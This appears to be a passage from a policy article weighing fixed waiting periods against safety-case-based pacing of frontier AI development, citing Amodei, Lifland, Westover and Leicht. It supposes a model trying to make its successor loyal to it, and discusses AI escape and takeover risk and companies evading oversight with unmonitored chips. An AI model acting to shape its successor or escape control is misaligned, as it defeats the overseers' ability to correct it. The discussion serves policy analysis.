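Anthropic's commitment is worded more narrowly than Amodei's proposed law. The company will not apply a new model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Because this covers only research with that aim, it would probably allow a safety project that happened to make models more capable. Amodei's proposed law would cover any use that enhances future models. Read literally, that includes routine jobs he considers unremarkable, such as writing code to filter training data. Banning the use of new models for these jobs would do little harm, because an older model can do them.

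Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it was helping with AI research, which Lifland and colleagues think is feasible with some practice. Ideally, Lifland and colleagues would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but they would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. A new model that writes examples for training its successor is a harder case. This isn't research in the ordinary sense, but the examples could pass on much of the model's ability, so the law should cover this use too.

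The compute records that Dean and Larsen propose would help by linking each research job to the AI agent that started it. An auditor could then check whether that agent was running a model still in its waiting period. As with a compute cap, the company could evade the rule by using unmonitored chips.

Use by other companies is also a problem. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project, argues that companies should ideally release models to the public before using them for their own AI research, at least once models can do nearly all of that research. The public would then see what the models could do before the models started building their successors. Anthropic instead began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and still had not released it to the public four months later.

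If a waiting period covered only a developer's own use of its new model, two companies could avoid it by each doing research with the other's model. Extending the rule to customers would prevent this, but the developer would then have to recognise and block AI research among customers' other uses.

### Pacing by safety case

A fixed wait holds back a safe model for as long as a dangerous one. Some people would therefore slow development only when a model's capabilities exceed what its safety measures can handle. In one version, which Westover calls "safety-case-based pacing", a company has to convince outside auditors that a new model will not cause harm or escape human control. If it fails, it has to stop development until it deals with their concerns.

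Amodei favours a rule like this, which would block training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. He had explained the aim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which argues for slowing capability progress enough for risk prevention to keep up.

In August, Lifland and colleagues made the case for safety-case pacing over a fixed waiting period. If a company caught its model trying to make the next model loyal to the current one, a waiting period would let the company use the model once the time was up, while safety-case pacing would require it to withdraw the model until it had fixed the problem. Unlike a fixed wait, safety-case pacing would also let a company progress faster by choosing safer methods, such as keeping a model's reasoning readable. Finally, most of the delay would come late, when the danger was greatest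 and more capable models could help with safety research.

Westover objects that such a regime could slow development too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge. Tests take time, and in the earlier checkpoint example, by the time the results came in, the model had received 2.7 times the compute it needed to reach the limit. Defenders can answer by proposing a threshold well below the dangerous level. But the larger the margin, the sooner development has to slow, which brings their position closer to Westover's.

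He also objects that approving or blocking deployments does nothing about theft. This is less of a problem for Amodei's version, which requires better security, but a thief could still steal a company's methods before the company had any model above the threshold.

Westover adds that promises to stop later are hard for others to trust, while a company that slows down now shows that it is serious. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause supports this point. A domestic law would solve much of this problem between American companies, because they could not simply withdraw from it. But it would not reassure China, and a last-minute halt would leave little time to negotiate.

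Westover also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and could end up giving dangerous work a stamp of approval. An illustration from Lifland and colleagues shows how precise that judgement would have to be. They suggest that each of three companies might be allowed to run a 1% risk per month of an irreversible AI takeover. Over 18 months, the total would be:

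1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) = 42%

If the auditors were wrong and the monthly risk was 2%, the total risk would be 66%. No current method can reliably tell those two monthly risks apart. A waiting period also needs tests, but comparing two models' capabilities is much easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

Westover concedes that safety-case pacing might also pause development for too long, delaying AI's benefits or letting an adversary build powerful AI first. This problem has the same cause as his worry that auditors would approve too much. If nobody can make a sound safety case, strict auditors will reject every powerful model and lenient ones will let dangerous models through. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so a strict regime in the United States alone could use up the whole American lead. The international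 ban that Westover hopes for might last much longer, but it would also apply to China.

The two sides agree more on the ideal system than on what to do first. In August, Lifland and colleagues' best guess was that a limit on assessed risk would be the best system in the long run, once assessors were ready. Westover also wants governments to develop a science of risk assessment, but he thinks the break-in at Hugging Face and recent security failures already justify slowing down. Someone who thinks current models are still fairly safe has less reason to accept a delay now.

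Leicht distinguishes three kinds of pacing: limits on inputs such as compute, safety gates that a developer must pass before continuing, and speed limits on progress itself. He recommends preparing all three and combining them in sequence. If a crisis comes before these are ready, he expects politicians to use blunt measures such as shutting down a company or banning new releases.

Amodei's waiting period, which he calls a speed limit, could include a safety gate. Every significantly more capable model would have to wait 90 days, and the agency could extend the wait if tests found a danger the company had not dealt with. To keep an extension from becoming a permanent ban by default, the law could require the agency to name the danger and renew its decision every 90 days.
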